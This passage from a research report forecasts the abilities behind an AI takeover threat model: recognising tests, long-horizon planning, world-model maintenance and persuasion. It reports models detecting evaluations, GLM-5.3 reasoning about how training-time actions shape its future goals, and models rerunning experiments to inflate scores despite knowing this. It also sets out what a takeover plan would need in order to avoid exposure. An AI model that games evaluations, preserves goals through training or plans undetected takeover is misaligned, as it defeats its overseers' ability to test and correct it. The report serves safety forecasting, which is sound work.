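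Several of the better detectors worked like this. An instruction-tuned Gemma 2 model with 9 billion parameters fell from 0.676 on the transcripts to 0.508 in this experiment, and Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.644 to 0.491. Both correctly labelled over 90% of the tests in benchmark style but almost none of the real requests in the same style. A Gemma 3 model with 1 billion parameters, which had no special success elsewhere, scored highest of the 32 models but reached only 0.622.

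Neutral paraphrases of SAD's questions about context also made 13 of 36 models significantly less accurate. The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, on the original questions. More heavily altered wording cut the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model's accuracy from 58% to 34%, but the probe still separated tests from real use almost perfectly. The information was therefore still available inside the model, but the model evidently didn't use it to answer.

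### Why the measures barely correlate

Nayan and colleagues compared six measures across the models, including detection on the transcripts, detection with format controlled, and the strength of the internal signal. Only one of the 15 pairs of measures had a significant correlation. Detection on the transcripts had a correlation of −0.18 with format-controlled detection and −0.11 with the internal signal. The researchers conclude that evaluation awareness is at least three weakly related things.

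The data rule out a strong positive relationship between the two kinds of detection, at least for these models, but not a weak one. With 32 models, a measured correlation of −0.18 is compatible with a true correlation between about −0.5 and 0.2.

A more basic reason for caution about extending the result to stronger models is that most models were close to guessing on the format-controlled prompts. The differences between their scores were therefore largely luck, so a weak correlation with general ability doesn't show that the two are unrelated in stronger models. The largest model in the study had 32 billion parameters, and the same measures might correlate much better among leading models.

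One of the six measures describes behavior rather than ability. It records how much a model's response to harmful requests changes when the wording presents the situation as hypothetical, real or graded. The only significant correlation was between this measure and skill at spotting tests. It was −0.79, so models that were better at spotting tests tended to change their responses less. The correlation was almost as strong after the researchers controlled for model size.

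### Whether larger models are better at it

*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* argues that evaluation awareness follows a scaling law. The researchers used probes to measure its internal signal in 15 models with 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters, and found that the signal grew with model size along a fairly smooth curve. They left out of the main analysis the Qwen family, whose signal didn't grow with size. They thought this might be because Qwen models had already seen benchmark questions in training.

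Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, included Qwen again and tested more sizes within each family. Among six Qwen 2.5 models, the evaluation-awareness signal was strongest at 3 billion parameters, dropped at 7 billion and only partly recovered at larger sizes. In Gemma 2 it weakened steadily, from 0.756 at 2 billion parameters to 0.586 at 27 billion. Manek also checked whether the models had memorised the questions and found no sign that they had, which weakens the reason for excluding Qwen.

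The models' answers didn't follow the internal signal closely either. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model had the strongest signal of the 11 models Manek tested, at 0.873, but its answers were no better than guessing. The 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model also answered at chance level, but an instruction-tuned version was among the best detectors in Nayan and colleagues' transcript test, so a forecaster's impression of the family would depend heavily on which result they saw. For small open models, then, size is a poor guide to evaluation awareness.

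Frontier models show a clearer trend. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could distinguish tests from real use in 746 transcripts. AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model scored highest in each of the three closed families, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. OpenAI's models rose from 0.78 to 0.80 to 0.83. Anthropic's improved the most, but its older model was a small Haiku and its newest a large Opus, so the gain mixes the effects of size and release date.

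This is the best evidence that evaluation awareness rises with general ability. Like the benchmark correlations, though, it could simply reflect progress over time.

The researchers also found that choosing the best prompts for each model, instead of using one set for all of them, raised AUROC by up to 0.08, about as much as a tenfold increase in size did among the open models. They corrected for the effect of prompt choice and for differences in style between the models that wrote the transcripts. However, they didn't vary format independently of whether a transcript came from a test or real use. The tests were largely short questions and answers, while the examples of real use included many coding sessions, so some of the frontier models' success could still come from recognising formats.

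### Using the knowledge without a prompt

In all these experiments, researchers ask the model whether something is a test. A model that answers well may never consider the question on its own. Among open models, unprompted remarks about being tested seem to be rare. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found no such remarks in at least 93.9% of responses from each of six models, and the rate was almost the same for Qwen3 models with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026), the rate of such remarks stayed below 5% in every condition for 11 of 15 models.

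Training can raise the rate considerably. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya of OpenAI examined a stage of training that improved the capabilities of the company's o3 model through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts at tasks. In tests of whether the model behaved as intended, the share of responses in which it mentioned such a test rose from 2% to 20.6% over this stage, even though the stage included no tests of that kind. In tests of capability, the share stayed at zero.

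This supports the view that self-location can appear as a by-product of training for something else. The figures count what the model mentioned, so they don't show that o3 became ten times better at detecting tests. Incentives also affected the rate. In one experiment, reasoning about evaluation increased during training when researchers told the model that scoring above a certain level would stop its release, but not when they told it that scoring below that level would.

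o3's understanding of its circumstances was also confused. It sometimes used "evaluation" and "training" interchangeably, and reasoned in detail about how something might grade its answer without settling which situation it was in. The researchers note that a model can correctly recognise a test and still be wrong about which answer the testers want.

A more recent case combines all three parts of self-location. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) is based on a review of transcripts from standard evaluations at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. In these transcripts, GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, occasionally considered how its actions might shape later versions of itself. For example, it reasoned that training could reinforce a bad action and make similar actions more likely in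 future, and took this into account when deciding what to do. Nobody had asked it to think about this, and the tasks didn't mention training.

To reason this way, a model has to know that training changes models like itself, judge that it may be in training, and choose its actions accordingly. GLM-5.3 may have been wrong about its circumstances, since the transcripts came from evaluations. It also seemed to be protecting goals it believed its developer wanted. But Højmark and Newman warn that a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to preserve those goals through training.

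The finding shows that a current model can do this, but not how the ability relates to general capability. It concerns one model, and "occasionally" is too vague to compare with rates in other models. Højmark and Newman guess that the reasoning developed from earlier habits of thinking about rewards during reinforcement learning. If so, two equally capable models could differ greatly in this ability because their developers trained them differently.

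Evidence is mixed on whether models' awareness of their situation changes what they do. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes one study in which adding or removing thoughts about evaluation changed how often models acted covertly, and another in which similar changes had at most small effects on open models' answers. Nayan and colleagues found that 35 open models complied with 18.0% of harmful requests on average. Compliance fell to 13.2% when the request mentioned a grader and to 12.2% when it described the situation as real. Models that behave well only when watched would not be expected to become more cautious in both cases.

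### One forecast or several

Self-location shouldn't have a single forecast. Developers can give a model facts about itself whenever they like, and whether it uses them unprompted depends heavily on training and incentives. General ability is probably most useful for forecasting how well models recognise tests, because frontier models have improved at this from one generation to the next. Even there, an index of general ability is better for predicting the direction of change than when models will reach a particular level.

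The illustrative question for self-location set its threshold at 95% correct labels. If a model's ratings of tests and of real use form two bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.89 corresponds to only about 81% correct, and reaching 95% would take an AUROC of about 0.99. This conversion fits Qwen3-14B's results well. Its AUROC of 0.714 implies 66% correct, which is what it achieved.

A forecaster could improve the question by requiring equal numbers of tests and real requests in each format, so that a model couldn't pass just by recognising multiple-choice questions. Running this test on frontier models from the same generation would also show whether the weak correlations among small models hold for them. If the models with the highest general scores were also the best at recognising tests in unfamiliar formats, there would be much less reason to forecast this ability separately.

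Even 95% might be too low a threshold for the takeover argument. If a system acted on its own judgement of whether it was being tested, and had a 95% chance of recognising each test, it would have less than a 1% chance of recognising all of 100 independent tests.

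## Long-horizon planning and world-model maintenance: one ability or two

Long-horizon planning and world-model maintenance are the two of the four abilities that are hardest to imagine existing separately, because a plan based on a wrong or outdated picture of the world will probably fail. Researchers have proved part of this dependence mathematically, but their proof mainly concerns knowing how the world works rather than tracking its current state.

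### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known measure of long-horizon planning is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR measures length by paying professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do tasks as quickly as they can. These professionals have about five years' experience on average. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that took one person an hour and another four hours counts as two hours long. For some tasks, METR relies on estimates instead.

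The model then attempts every task six times, and METR checks suspicious successes by hand in case the model cheated. Finally, METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results. On this curve, the chance that a model completes a task of length *t* is

1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ),

where *h* is the time horizon and *b* controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is two hours and *b* is 1, the model has an 80% chance of completing a half-hour task, a 50% chance with a two-hour task and a 20% chance with an eight-hour task.

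A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, and models are typically several times faster at the tasks they complete. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A typical long task is more like debugging a complicated program, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

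*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the method, reported that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. Time horizons would grow about 3.3-fold in a year at the old rate and about tenfold at the new one. The best public models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. They now reach up to 27 hours, or more than three working days, on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. METR had warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its earlier tasks.

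Some of these doublings were easier than others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 were almost equally hard for AI, while outside that range difficulty rose fairly steadily. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore took much less improvement than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the earlier growth less impressive, but the recent growth from 1 hour to 27 hours happened entirely above the 2-to-30-minute range.

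A bigger reservation is that METR's tasks are tidier than most work. They are self-contained, and a newcomer can do them without knowing about earlier conversations. METR has found that models do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result than when it is checked automatically. It expects time horizons for different kinds of valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

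*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of task that models can complete on benchmarks, their benchmark horizon, with the length they complete in real work at OpenAI and Google, both at 80% reliability. The benchmark horizon was 33 times the real-work figure at OpenAI and 41 times at Google. At OpenAI's ratio, a model with an eight-hour benchmark horizon would complete real tasks of only about 15 minutes. These ratios are rough because Naam estimated the benchmark horizons from general capability scores, and the companies may not define a task as METR does. Epoch AI found a similar shortfall when it tried six models on its own staff's work. None met the standard it expects of an employee, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026).

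### Small errors over many steps

Because small error rates compound, small improvements in reliability can make much longer tasks possible. If each of *n* steps succeeds independently with probability *p*, and any failed step makes the whole task fail, the task succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. Raising *p* from 99% to 99.9% therefore raises the success rate of a 100-step task from 37% to 90%.

The table adds error recovery to this calculation. Every step has a 1% chance of going wrong, and the rows differ only in the share of errors the agent repairs.

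| Errors repaired | Unrepaired errors per step | Success over 100 steps | Length completed half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 37% | 69 steps |
| Half | 0.5% | 61% | 138 steps |
| 90% | 0.1% | 90% | 693 steps |
| 99% | 0.01% | 99% | 6,931 steps |

An agent that repairs 90% of its errors does as well as one that makes a tenth as many and repairs none. If its repair rate rises from 90% to 99%, it can complete tasks ten times as long, even if it makes mistakes just as often. Repairs take extra time, but not much if mistakes are rare.

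An agent has to notice a mistake before it can repair it, and noticing requires an accurate picture of the current situation. A bookkeeper who wrongly believes an invoice has gone out won't send it. Long-horizon planning therefore depends most directly on world-model maintenance when the agent has to recover from mistakes.

Some errors can't be repaired, such as sending a confidential file to a journalist. If one error in ten is of this kind, an agent with a 1% error rate can never do better than the 90% row, however good it is at recovery. Many of the errors a system could make while carrying out a takeover plan would probably be of this kind, because people who discovered the plan wouldn't forget it. The system would have to avoid those errors by correctly predicting what would expose it.

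A takeover would also need better odds than 50%. METR doesn't publish a time horizon for 99% reliability. Measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short. If errors arrived at a constant rate, a model with a 50% time horizon of 27 hours would have a 99% chance of success only on tasks of up to about 23 minutes.

Real errors don't occur at a constant rate, though. METR looked at how GPT-5, which had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, did on tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Random slips wouldn't produce this pattern, because a model with a 50% chance of success on each of six attempts has only a 3% chance of getting the same result every time. So GPT-5 probably failed many of the tasks it did because they required something it couldn't do,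 and more careful work on the other steps wouldn't have helped.

### Why planning should require a world model

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that an agent that is good at a wide enough range of long tasks must have a model of the world. Other planners might not need one. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour can come from reacting to what is there.

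The proof concerns an environment with a set of states. In each state the agent chooses an action, which leads to each possible next state with some probability *P*. In the proof, a world model is a set of estimates of all these probabilities. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals the agent has to achieve in order, and its depth *n* is the number of sub-goals. Goals can also offer alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either mend a machine or find an engineer and report the fault.

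The failure rate δ sets how far the agent may fall short of the best possible agent. If the best possible agent would achieve a goal 80% of the time and δ is 10%, the agent must achieve it at least 72% of the time. The theorem requires this for every goal up to depth *n*, although the proof uses only a few of them. The result's scope also depends on the theorem's other main assumptions.

| Assumption | What it leaves out |
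|---|---|
| The agent can get from any state to any other | Irreversible events, such as a death |
| The probabilities never change | New laws, better security, people who learn |
| The agent sees the current state in full | Secrets, and any risk of losing track |
| The agent makes the same choice whenever its history and goal are the same | Deliberately random behaviour |

Under these assumptions, the agent's choices alone determine an estimate of every probability *P*, and the error in each estimate is at most

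√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For an action that works half the time, if an agent with a 10% failure rate can handle goals with 51 sub-goals, the estimate of the action's success rate is guaranteed to be within about 10.5 percentage points of the truth. With 201 sub-goals, it is within about 5.3 points. An agent with a 90% failure rate has to handle 451 sub-goals for the same 10.5-point guarantee. So even an unreliable agent must have an accurate model if it can handle goals with enough sub-goals.

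Richens and colleagues recover the agent's world model by giving the agent either-or goals and watching which alternative it chooses. Suppose a researcher wants to know what a robot's choices imply about how likely a sticky door is to open at each push. She tells the robot to push the door 100 times, but first it must press one of two buttons to bet that the door will open either at most *k* times or more than *k* times. A competent robot will bet on more than *k* when *k* is 10 and at most *k* when *k* is 95. If the robot switches when *k* is about 70, its choices imply that the door opens about 70% of the time. She can repeat this for other actions and states until she has the whole model, without looking inside the robot.

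In experiments, the method recovered accurate models even from agents that badly violated the competence requirement, and the average error shrank as the agents learned to achieve deeper goals.

The proof applies only to agents that plan beyond the next step. Richens and colleagues also proved that if an agent is only guaranteed to be perfect at immediate goals, nobody can recover a useful model from its choices. Such an agent only has to know which action is most likely to work. It would press the same button whether the two buttons' chances of working were 90% and 80% or 9% and 8%, so its choice wouldn't reveal the actual chances.

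Even a competent long-range planner may know little about rare events. If an event has a probability of 1%, the agent with 51 sub-goals and a 10% failure rate could be wrong by about 2.1 percentage points, so it might treat the event as impossible or as three times as likely as it is. This error would hardly matter in ordinary work, but a plan to take power would depend on events that have never happened before.

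The assumptions of full visibility and fixed probabilities matter most for the four abilities, because an agent that always sees the current state can't lose track of it, and an agent in a world whose rules never change has nothing to update. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment, which brings it closer to real conditions. But the original theorem shows only that a good general planner must know how its world works, and experiments are needed to find out whether the planner could keep that knowledge current.

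### The taxi model and its map

An experiment on taxi routes once looked like a strong case for separating the two abilities. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the kind of neural network behind most language models, on turn-by-turn taxi routes through Manhattan. Given a starting point, a destination and the turns so far, the network had to predict the next turn. The most accurate version, trained on random routes, chose legal turns 99% of the time.

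But when the researchers reconstructed the street map that the network's routes implied, it was incoherent, and some of its streets ran in physically impossible directions. Random errors didn't seem to explain this, because a map reconstructed from correct routes with errors added at the network's own rate was much closer to the real one. The network also did badly when forced to take detours. It seemed to get around the city well without an accurate model of how the streets connected.

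Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the internal activity of the same network and found an accurate map after all. For 99.4% of intersections, the network represented exactly the legal moves. They also found a running estimate of the taxi's position and a signal for the direction of the destination. When they disabled the direction signal, the taxi still made legal turns but had great difficulty reaching distant destinations.

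Most of the illegal turns happened because the network lost track of the taxi's position. The network stored more than 4,500 intersections in overlapping patterns of activity. When a taxi had made at least 60 moves and was at least 20 moves from its destination, the signal for its true position weakened and signals for other intersections interfered. The network then sometimes chose a turn that would have been legal at another intersection. Taxis were in this situation 0.1% of the time in normal use but 5.4% of the time in the test that produced the incoherent map. When the researchers strengthened the true signal or removed the interference, the chance of an illegal turn fell sharply.

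A tourist with a perfect map will also take wrong turns if she thinks she is one street further north than she is. Someone who drew the city from her route might conclude that her map was wrong. Beckmann and colleagues found a similar problem with another of the 2024 tests, which checked whether the network treated two routes to the same corner alike. It often didn't, but in all 146 pairs of routes they examined, its internal activity placed both taxis at the correct corner. The errors arose on the difficult journeys that followed.

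For this network, then, the 2024 result supports a separation between knowing the streets, knowing one's position and heading for a destination. It no longer supports the idea that a system can navigate well with an incoherent map. In the training run that Beckmann and colleagues studied, the network learned legal moves and directions to the goal before it learned to locate itself precisely. The network is small by current standards and was trained for only one task, and Manhattan's streets stayed the same throughout, so the experiment can't show how well such a system would update its map.

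### Losing track of a business

A simulated business tests world-model maintenance more directly, because stock, orders and prices change while the agent works. In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) had language models run a vending machine in a simulation lasting roughly 2,000 messages. The agent had to order products, restock the machine and set prices, and each decision was simple.

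Some runs by the best models were very successful, but every model struggled to stay coherent for the whole simulation. Even Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the most capable model in the test, had disastrous runs. Failures typically began when the agent misread its situation, for instance by believing that an order had already arrived. It would then pursue irrelevant problems or abandon the business. Performance usually stalled well after the models' memory was full, so a larger memory alone might not have solved the problem.

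These failures are evidence both for and against treating the two abilities as one. The plans failed because the agents lost track of the facts, so in practice planning depended on world-model maintenance. But the same models ran the business well in other runs, which means they understood how a vending machine makes money. They had the general knowledge that the theorem requires of a planner, but failed at keeping track of the facts, a task the theorem's assumptions leave out.

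The models in that experiment are now old, and developers have since made much harder simulations. Vending-Bench 2 lasts a simulated year and includes dishonest suppliers. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) has agents run online businesses whose suppliers negotiate prices, and *AutoVend* (2026) tests how well they run vending operations of different sizes. Most of these simulations judge an agent mainly by its final balance. A low balance could mean that the agent chose a bad strategy or that it forgot what was in the warehouse. *AutoVend* acknowledges that final results reveal little about why agents succeed or fail, and describes newer tests that trace gains and losses to particular actions. Forecasters need that kind of detail to separate planning from world-model maintenance.

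Models still have trouble maintaining a world model in some settings. Epoch AI found in July 2026 that models hardly learned from repeated games of Earthborne Rangers. In a study of AI research the same year, agents with a budget and a deadline showed little sense of how much of either they had left, even though they could check their spending at any time.

### Carrying out a project and choosing one

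In that study, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could do more than improve a known score. They took the central research questions of two unpublished papers and had an agent using Claude Opus 4.8 work on each question for up to six days. For each question, the agent had $3,000 to spend on the model, extra credits for experiments and full internet access. The researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

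The agents wrote the code, ran the experiments and produced two complete papers without human help. The reviewers rejected both, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6. The agents had started with ideas much like those of the human researchers, but they tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets, found nothing, and presented the lack of evidence as a discovery.

The way the two agents handled criticism is especially relevant to long-horizon planning. They sent their drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times and never got an acceptance. The reviewers found many of the faults that human experts later found, and the agents responded by adding caveats. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours, and neither fundamentally changed its approach afterwards. They finished with time to spare and had used less than half of their model budget.

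In the step-reliability calculation, an agent that notices an error can repair it and continue. The agents here were told about their errors but continued without fixing them. They could backtrack from a failed experiment but not from a poor research design. Making each step more reliable wouldn't have helped much, because they would still have been running the wrong experiment.

The study covers only two papers. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the submissions, and they may have preferred their own methods. But Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, and saw nearly all the same failures.

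*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, by Owen and Bye (2026) of Epoch AI, describes a test with a more exact measure of success. They asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a training technique as good as one human researchers had recently published, which the models had never seen. Each model had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access. Sol's technique achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement, after adjusting for how much it slowed training, apparently by copying older methods. Fable 5's technique didn't improve performance.

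Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a good score, although their reasoning showed they knew this would inflate the results. This behaviour is partly a matter of propensity, because recognising that the evidence was worthless took some research judgement. Their failure to invent anything useful is better evidence about their ability.

Poor execution also held the models back, even when they already knew which approach was worth trying. By the time Owen and Bye finished, newer models had probably seen the human technique in their training data. GPT-6 Astra based its method on part of that technique and got the highest score, but still fell short of the original. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to reproduce the technique and gave up after several disappointing experiments. Choosing a project and carrying it out are therefore different skills, and current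 models need to improve at both.

METR's latest tests had similar results. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, describes two tasks that required judgement. Models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff found none of them useful. Models also scored philosophical arguments, and did worse than people. Some of this weakness may come from training, since developers can't score a choice of research direction as quickly as they can score code. But Kinniment and colleagues report improvement on tasks that are hard to score, so it may not last.

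Long-horizon planning, as defined here, includes both choosing the steps and carrying them out. METR's main figures mostly measure the carrying out, because the tasks come with a clear statement of what counts as success. The 27-hour figure is therefore evidence that AI systems will soon complete long assignments, but much weaker evidence that they will soon choose good long-term strategies. People could still supply the strategy, for example if an intelligence agency used AI to seize power, so the systems' weak strategic judgement would mainly reduce the risk from systems acting alone.

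### Where the two have to rise together

Long-horizon planning and world-model maintenance depend on each other more in some tasks than in others, mostly according to whether the agent can look up the current state when it needs to.

| Task | Maintenance that long plans require | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a large program alone | Little | The files stay as the agent left them, and it can read them again |
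| Running a shop | Knowledge of stock, orders and prices | The facts change, but the agent can check most of them |
| Gaining political power | Knowledge of what many people intend and suspect | The facts change, people hide them, and asking may arouse suspicion |

Brooks's view is mostly right for software. An agent that forgets what a file contains can open it, and one that isn't sure whether a change worked can run the program. Time horizons on METR's tasks could therefore grow from days to months with only modest improvement in world-model maintenance. The agent would still need to know how software behaves, as the theorem suggests, but that changes little from week to week.

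A plan to take power is at the other extreme, because the agent couldn't look up the current state of the world in a file. Over months, an agent that didn't update its world model would make errors it couldn't detect and so couldn't repair. For plans like this, a forecaster shouldn't expect long-horizon planning to reach a dangerous level until world-model maintenance does too.

World-model maintenance depends much less on long-horizon planning than planning does on maintenance. A system could follow the news, keep an accurate record of every government's ministers and policies, and predict elections well without ever carrying out a plan of its own. Drexler's superhuman translator would be similar, as long as its developers kept its knowledge up to date. So good maintenance is only weak evidence that long-horizon planning is close, while success at long plans in a changing world is strong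 evidence of good maintenance.

One complication is that another system can maintain the world model. A company could connect a planning agent to a database that records every delivery and payment, so the agent would only need to consult it. This would probably have prevented some of the failures in *Vending-Bench*. It would help less with facts that nobody records, such as whether a colleague is about to resign. It would also fail if the agent didn't check the database, as when the research agents ignored their own budgets.

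Researchers could use existing business simulations to measure how much the two abilities depend on each other. They could run each model through the same simulation twice, and in one run give the agent a correct summary of its stock, orders and cash every morning. If the summary made a large difference, poor world-model maintenance was holding the agent back, and if it made almost none, the problem was the agent's planning. Repeating the test with each new generation of models would show whether the summary helps less as time horizons grow. If its benefit disappeared at about the same pace as horizons grew, one forecast for both abilities would be reasonable, at least for running a business. If agents still needed the summary as their time horizons went from days to months, forecasters should treat the two abilities separately.

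## Persuasion: whether it grows with scale or with special training

A system can plan well and keep an accurate picture of the world without being persuasive. But the gains in size and general ability that make models better at planning might also make them better at changing minds. Experiments on tens of thousands of people suggest that this is partly true. Larger models are somewhat more persuasive, but among the leading models, training and instructions matter more than size. Most of the experiments measure the effect of one short conversation, though, and a takeover would probably require much more than that.

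### How to measure a change of opinion

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) tested 19 language models in conversations with 76,977 adults in the UK, covering 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with statements about an issue from 0 to 100, talked to a model for two to ten turns, and then rated the same statements again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers told the model which position to argue for and gave it one of eight sets of instructions, such as to tell stories, appeal to the listener's moral values or present facts.

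The persuasive effect is the difference in average final opinion between participants who had a persuasive conversation and a control group that didn't. If the control group finished at 52 and the other group at 62, the effect would be 10 points. A 10-point effect could mean that everyone moved by 10 points, or that a fifth of the participants moved by 50 and the rest didn't move.

Talking to GPT-4o changed opinions 41% more than reading a 200-word message it had written. A month later, 36% to 42% of the conversation's effect remained.

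### Compute against training

The table shows how much several changes added to the persuasive effect in these experiments. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model.

| Change | Points added |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much compute | 1.59 |
| A hundred times as much compute (projected) | 3.19 |
| OpenAI's newer training of GPT-4o (March 2025 instead of August 2024) | 3.50 |
| Choosing each reply with a reward model, for open Llama models | 2.32 |
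| Choosing each reply with a reward model, for leading companies' models | 0.63 |
| Telling the model to give facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.29 |
| Giving the model personal information about the listener | 0.43 |

The link with compute was clearest among open models that the researchers had trained for conversation in exactly the same way, where a tenfold increase in compute went with a persuasive effect 1.83 points larger. Among models that companies had trained by their own methods, the figure was only 0.32, with a plausible range from −1.18 to 1.85. That range includes the overall figure of 1.59, so compute may still matter for leading models, but other factors can easily outweigh it. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o had an effect of 11.8 points, compared with 10.5 for GPT-4.5 and 9.1 for Grok 3, although outside estimates suggest that those two models used about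 five and twelve times as much compute, respectively.

The two versions of GPT-4o are probably the same size, so the 3.5-point difference between them must come mostly from the later stages of training. At 1.59 points per tenfold increase in compute, the same improvement from scale would take about 160 times as much compute. Outsiders don't know what OpenAI changed, or whether it was trying to make the model more persuasive.

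Hackenburg and colleagues also trained models specifically to persuade. They used 56,283 conversations to build a reward model, a version of GPT-4o that predicts how much a reply will change the listener's mind. At each turn, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies and the reward model picked one. This raised the persuasive effect of a small Llama model with 8 billion parameters from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which was trained with roughly fifty times as much compute. Training models to imitate about 9,000 successful conversations had no significant effect.

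A test of the small model alone would have missed this improvement. The method did much less for the leading companies' models, possibly because their draft replies were so similar that the reward model's choice among them made little difference.

An earlier experiment gives a different reason to expect larger models to be only slightly more persuasive. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, had 24 models write 720 messages about American political issues and tested the messages on 25,982 people. The leading models were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size. Larger models' advantage seemed to come from basic task completion (writing coherently and staying on topic), and most of it disappeared once the researchers adjusted for this.

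Adjusting for coherence doesn't show that general ability is irrelevant, because writing coherently is one of the ways general ability makes a model persuasive. A better reading is that persuasion by a single message needs a modest level of general ability, which leading models already have. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes a similar pattern in following instructions, where larger models were better than one with 7 billion parameters at becoming more or less persuasive on request.

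Conversation leaves more room for improvement, because a model has to answer objections it couldn't predict. But even the conversational figure implies that gaining another 10 points from scale alone would take about two million times as much compute. A forecaster who expects persuasiveness to rise quickly therefore has to expect the gains to come from training methods, which can change from one model version to the next.

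### Many facts, delivered quickly

The most successful instruction was to present facts and evidence, which produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the bare instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Several psychologically subtler strategies did worse than the bare instruction, including appealing to the listener's moral values and asking at length about their views. In the *Science* experiments, the number of checkable claims a model made per conversation accounted for 44% of the explainable differences in persuasiveness.

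Models that made more claims also made more false ones. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and 62% were accurate. With other instructions it made fewer than ten, and 78% were accurate. The false claims themselves don't seem to persuade people, since telling a large Llama model to make up information increased its false claims without making it more persuasive. The more likely explanation for the drop in accuracy is that a model producing many factual claims runs out of accurate ones.

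A contest with expert humans gives more direct evidence about why volume matters. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading AI models with several groups of people in text conversations, with large cash prizes. Ordinary members of the public changed opinions by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, elite debaters (including four world champions) by 8.3, and the AI models by about 13. The debaters reached 9.7 after eight hours of practising against the AI and studying what it would have said in their place. None of the 318 estimates for individual people was above the AI average.

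The AI models wrote 294-word replies almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers made the models write at human length and speed, checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the models did no better than the coached debaters.

So the advantage over experts came from speed and volume. This kind of persuasion is closer to supplying many facts quickly than to skilled manipulation. It depends on broad knowledge, which models gain as their general ability improves, and this may explain why it appeared without special training. Takeover arguments often assume a different skill. Thirty-seven facts might change someone's mind about rail fares, but it's much less obvious that they would persuade an engineer to hand over a password.

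### Nine tests that rank models differently

If persuasion were one ability, different tests of it should at least identify the same models as good at it. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) adapted nine published tests and ran them on the same fifteen models, from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1. In most of the tests, the listener was another AI model, usually GPT-4.1 mini.

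The researchers left one test out of most of their analysis because its results weren't reliable. Among the other eight, the average correlation between two tests' rankings of the models was 0.25. Seven models each came first on at least one of the nine tests. Little of the disagreement is due to chance, because each of the eight tests ranked the models in much the same order when the researchers scored half of its items at a time.

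The table shows how closely scores on each test track general ability, measured as the average of a knowledge and reasoning test and an instruction-following test. Rational persuasion is open argument, and manipulation is covert influence, such as deception.

| Test | What the model has to do | Type | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective Opinion | Win support for a debatable claim | Rational | 0.90 |
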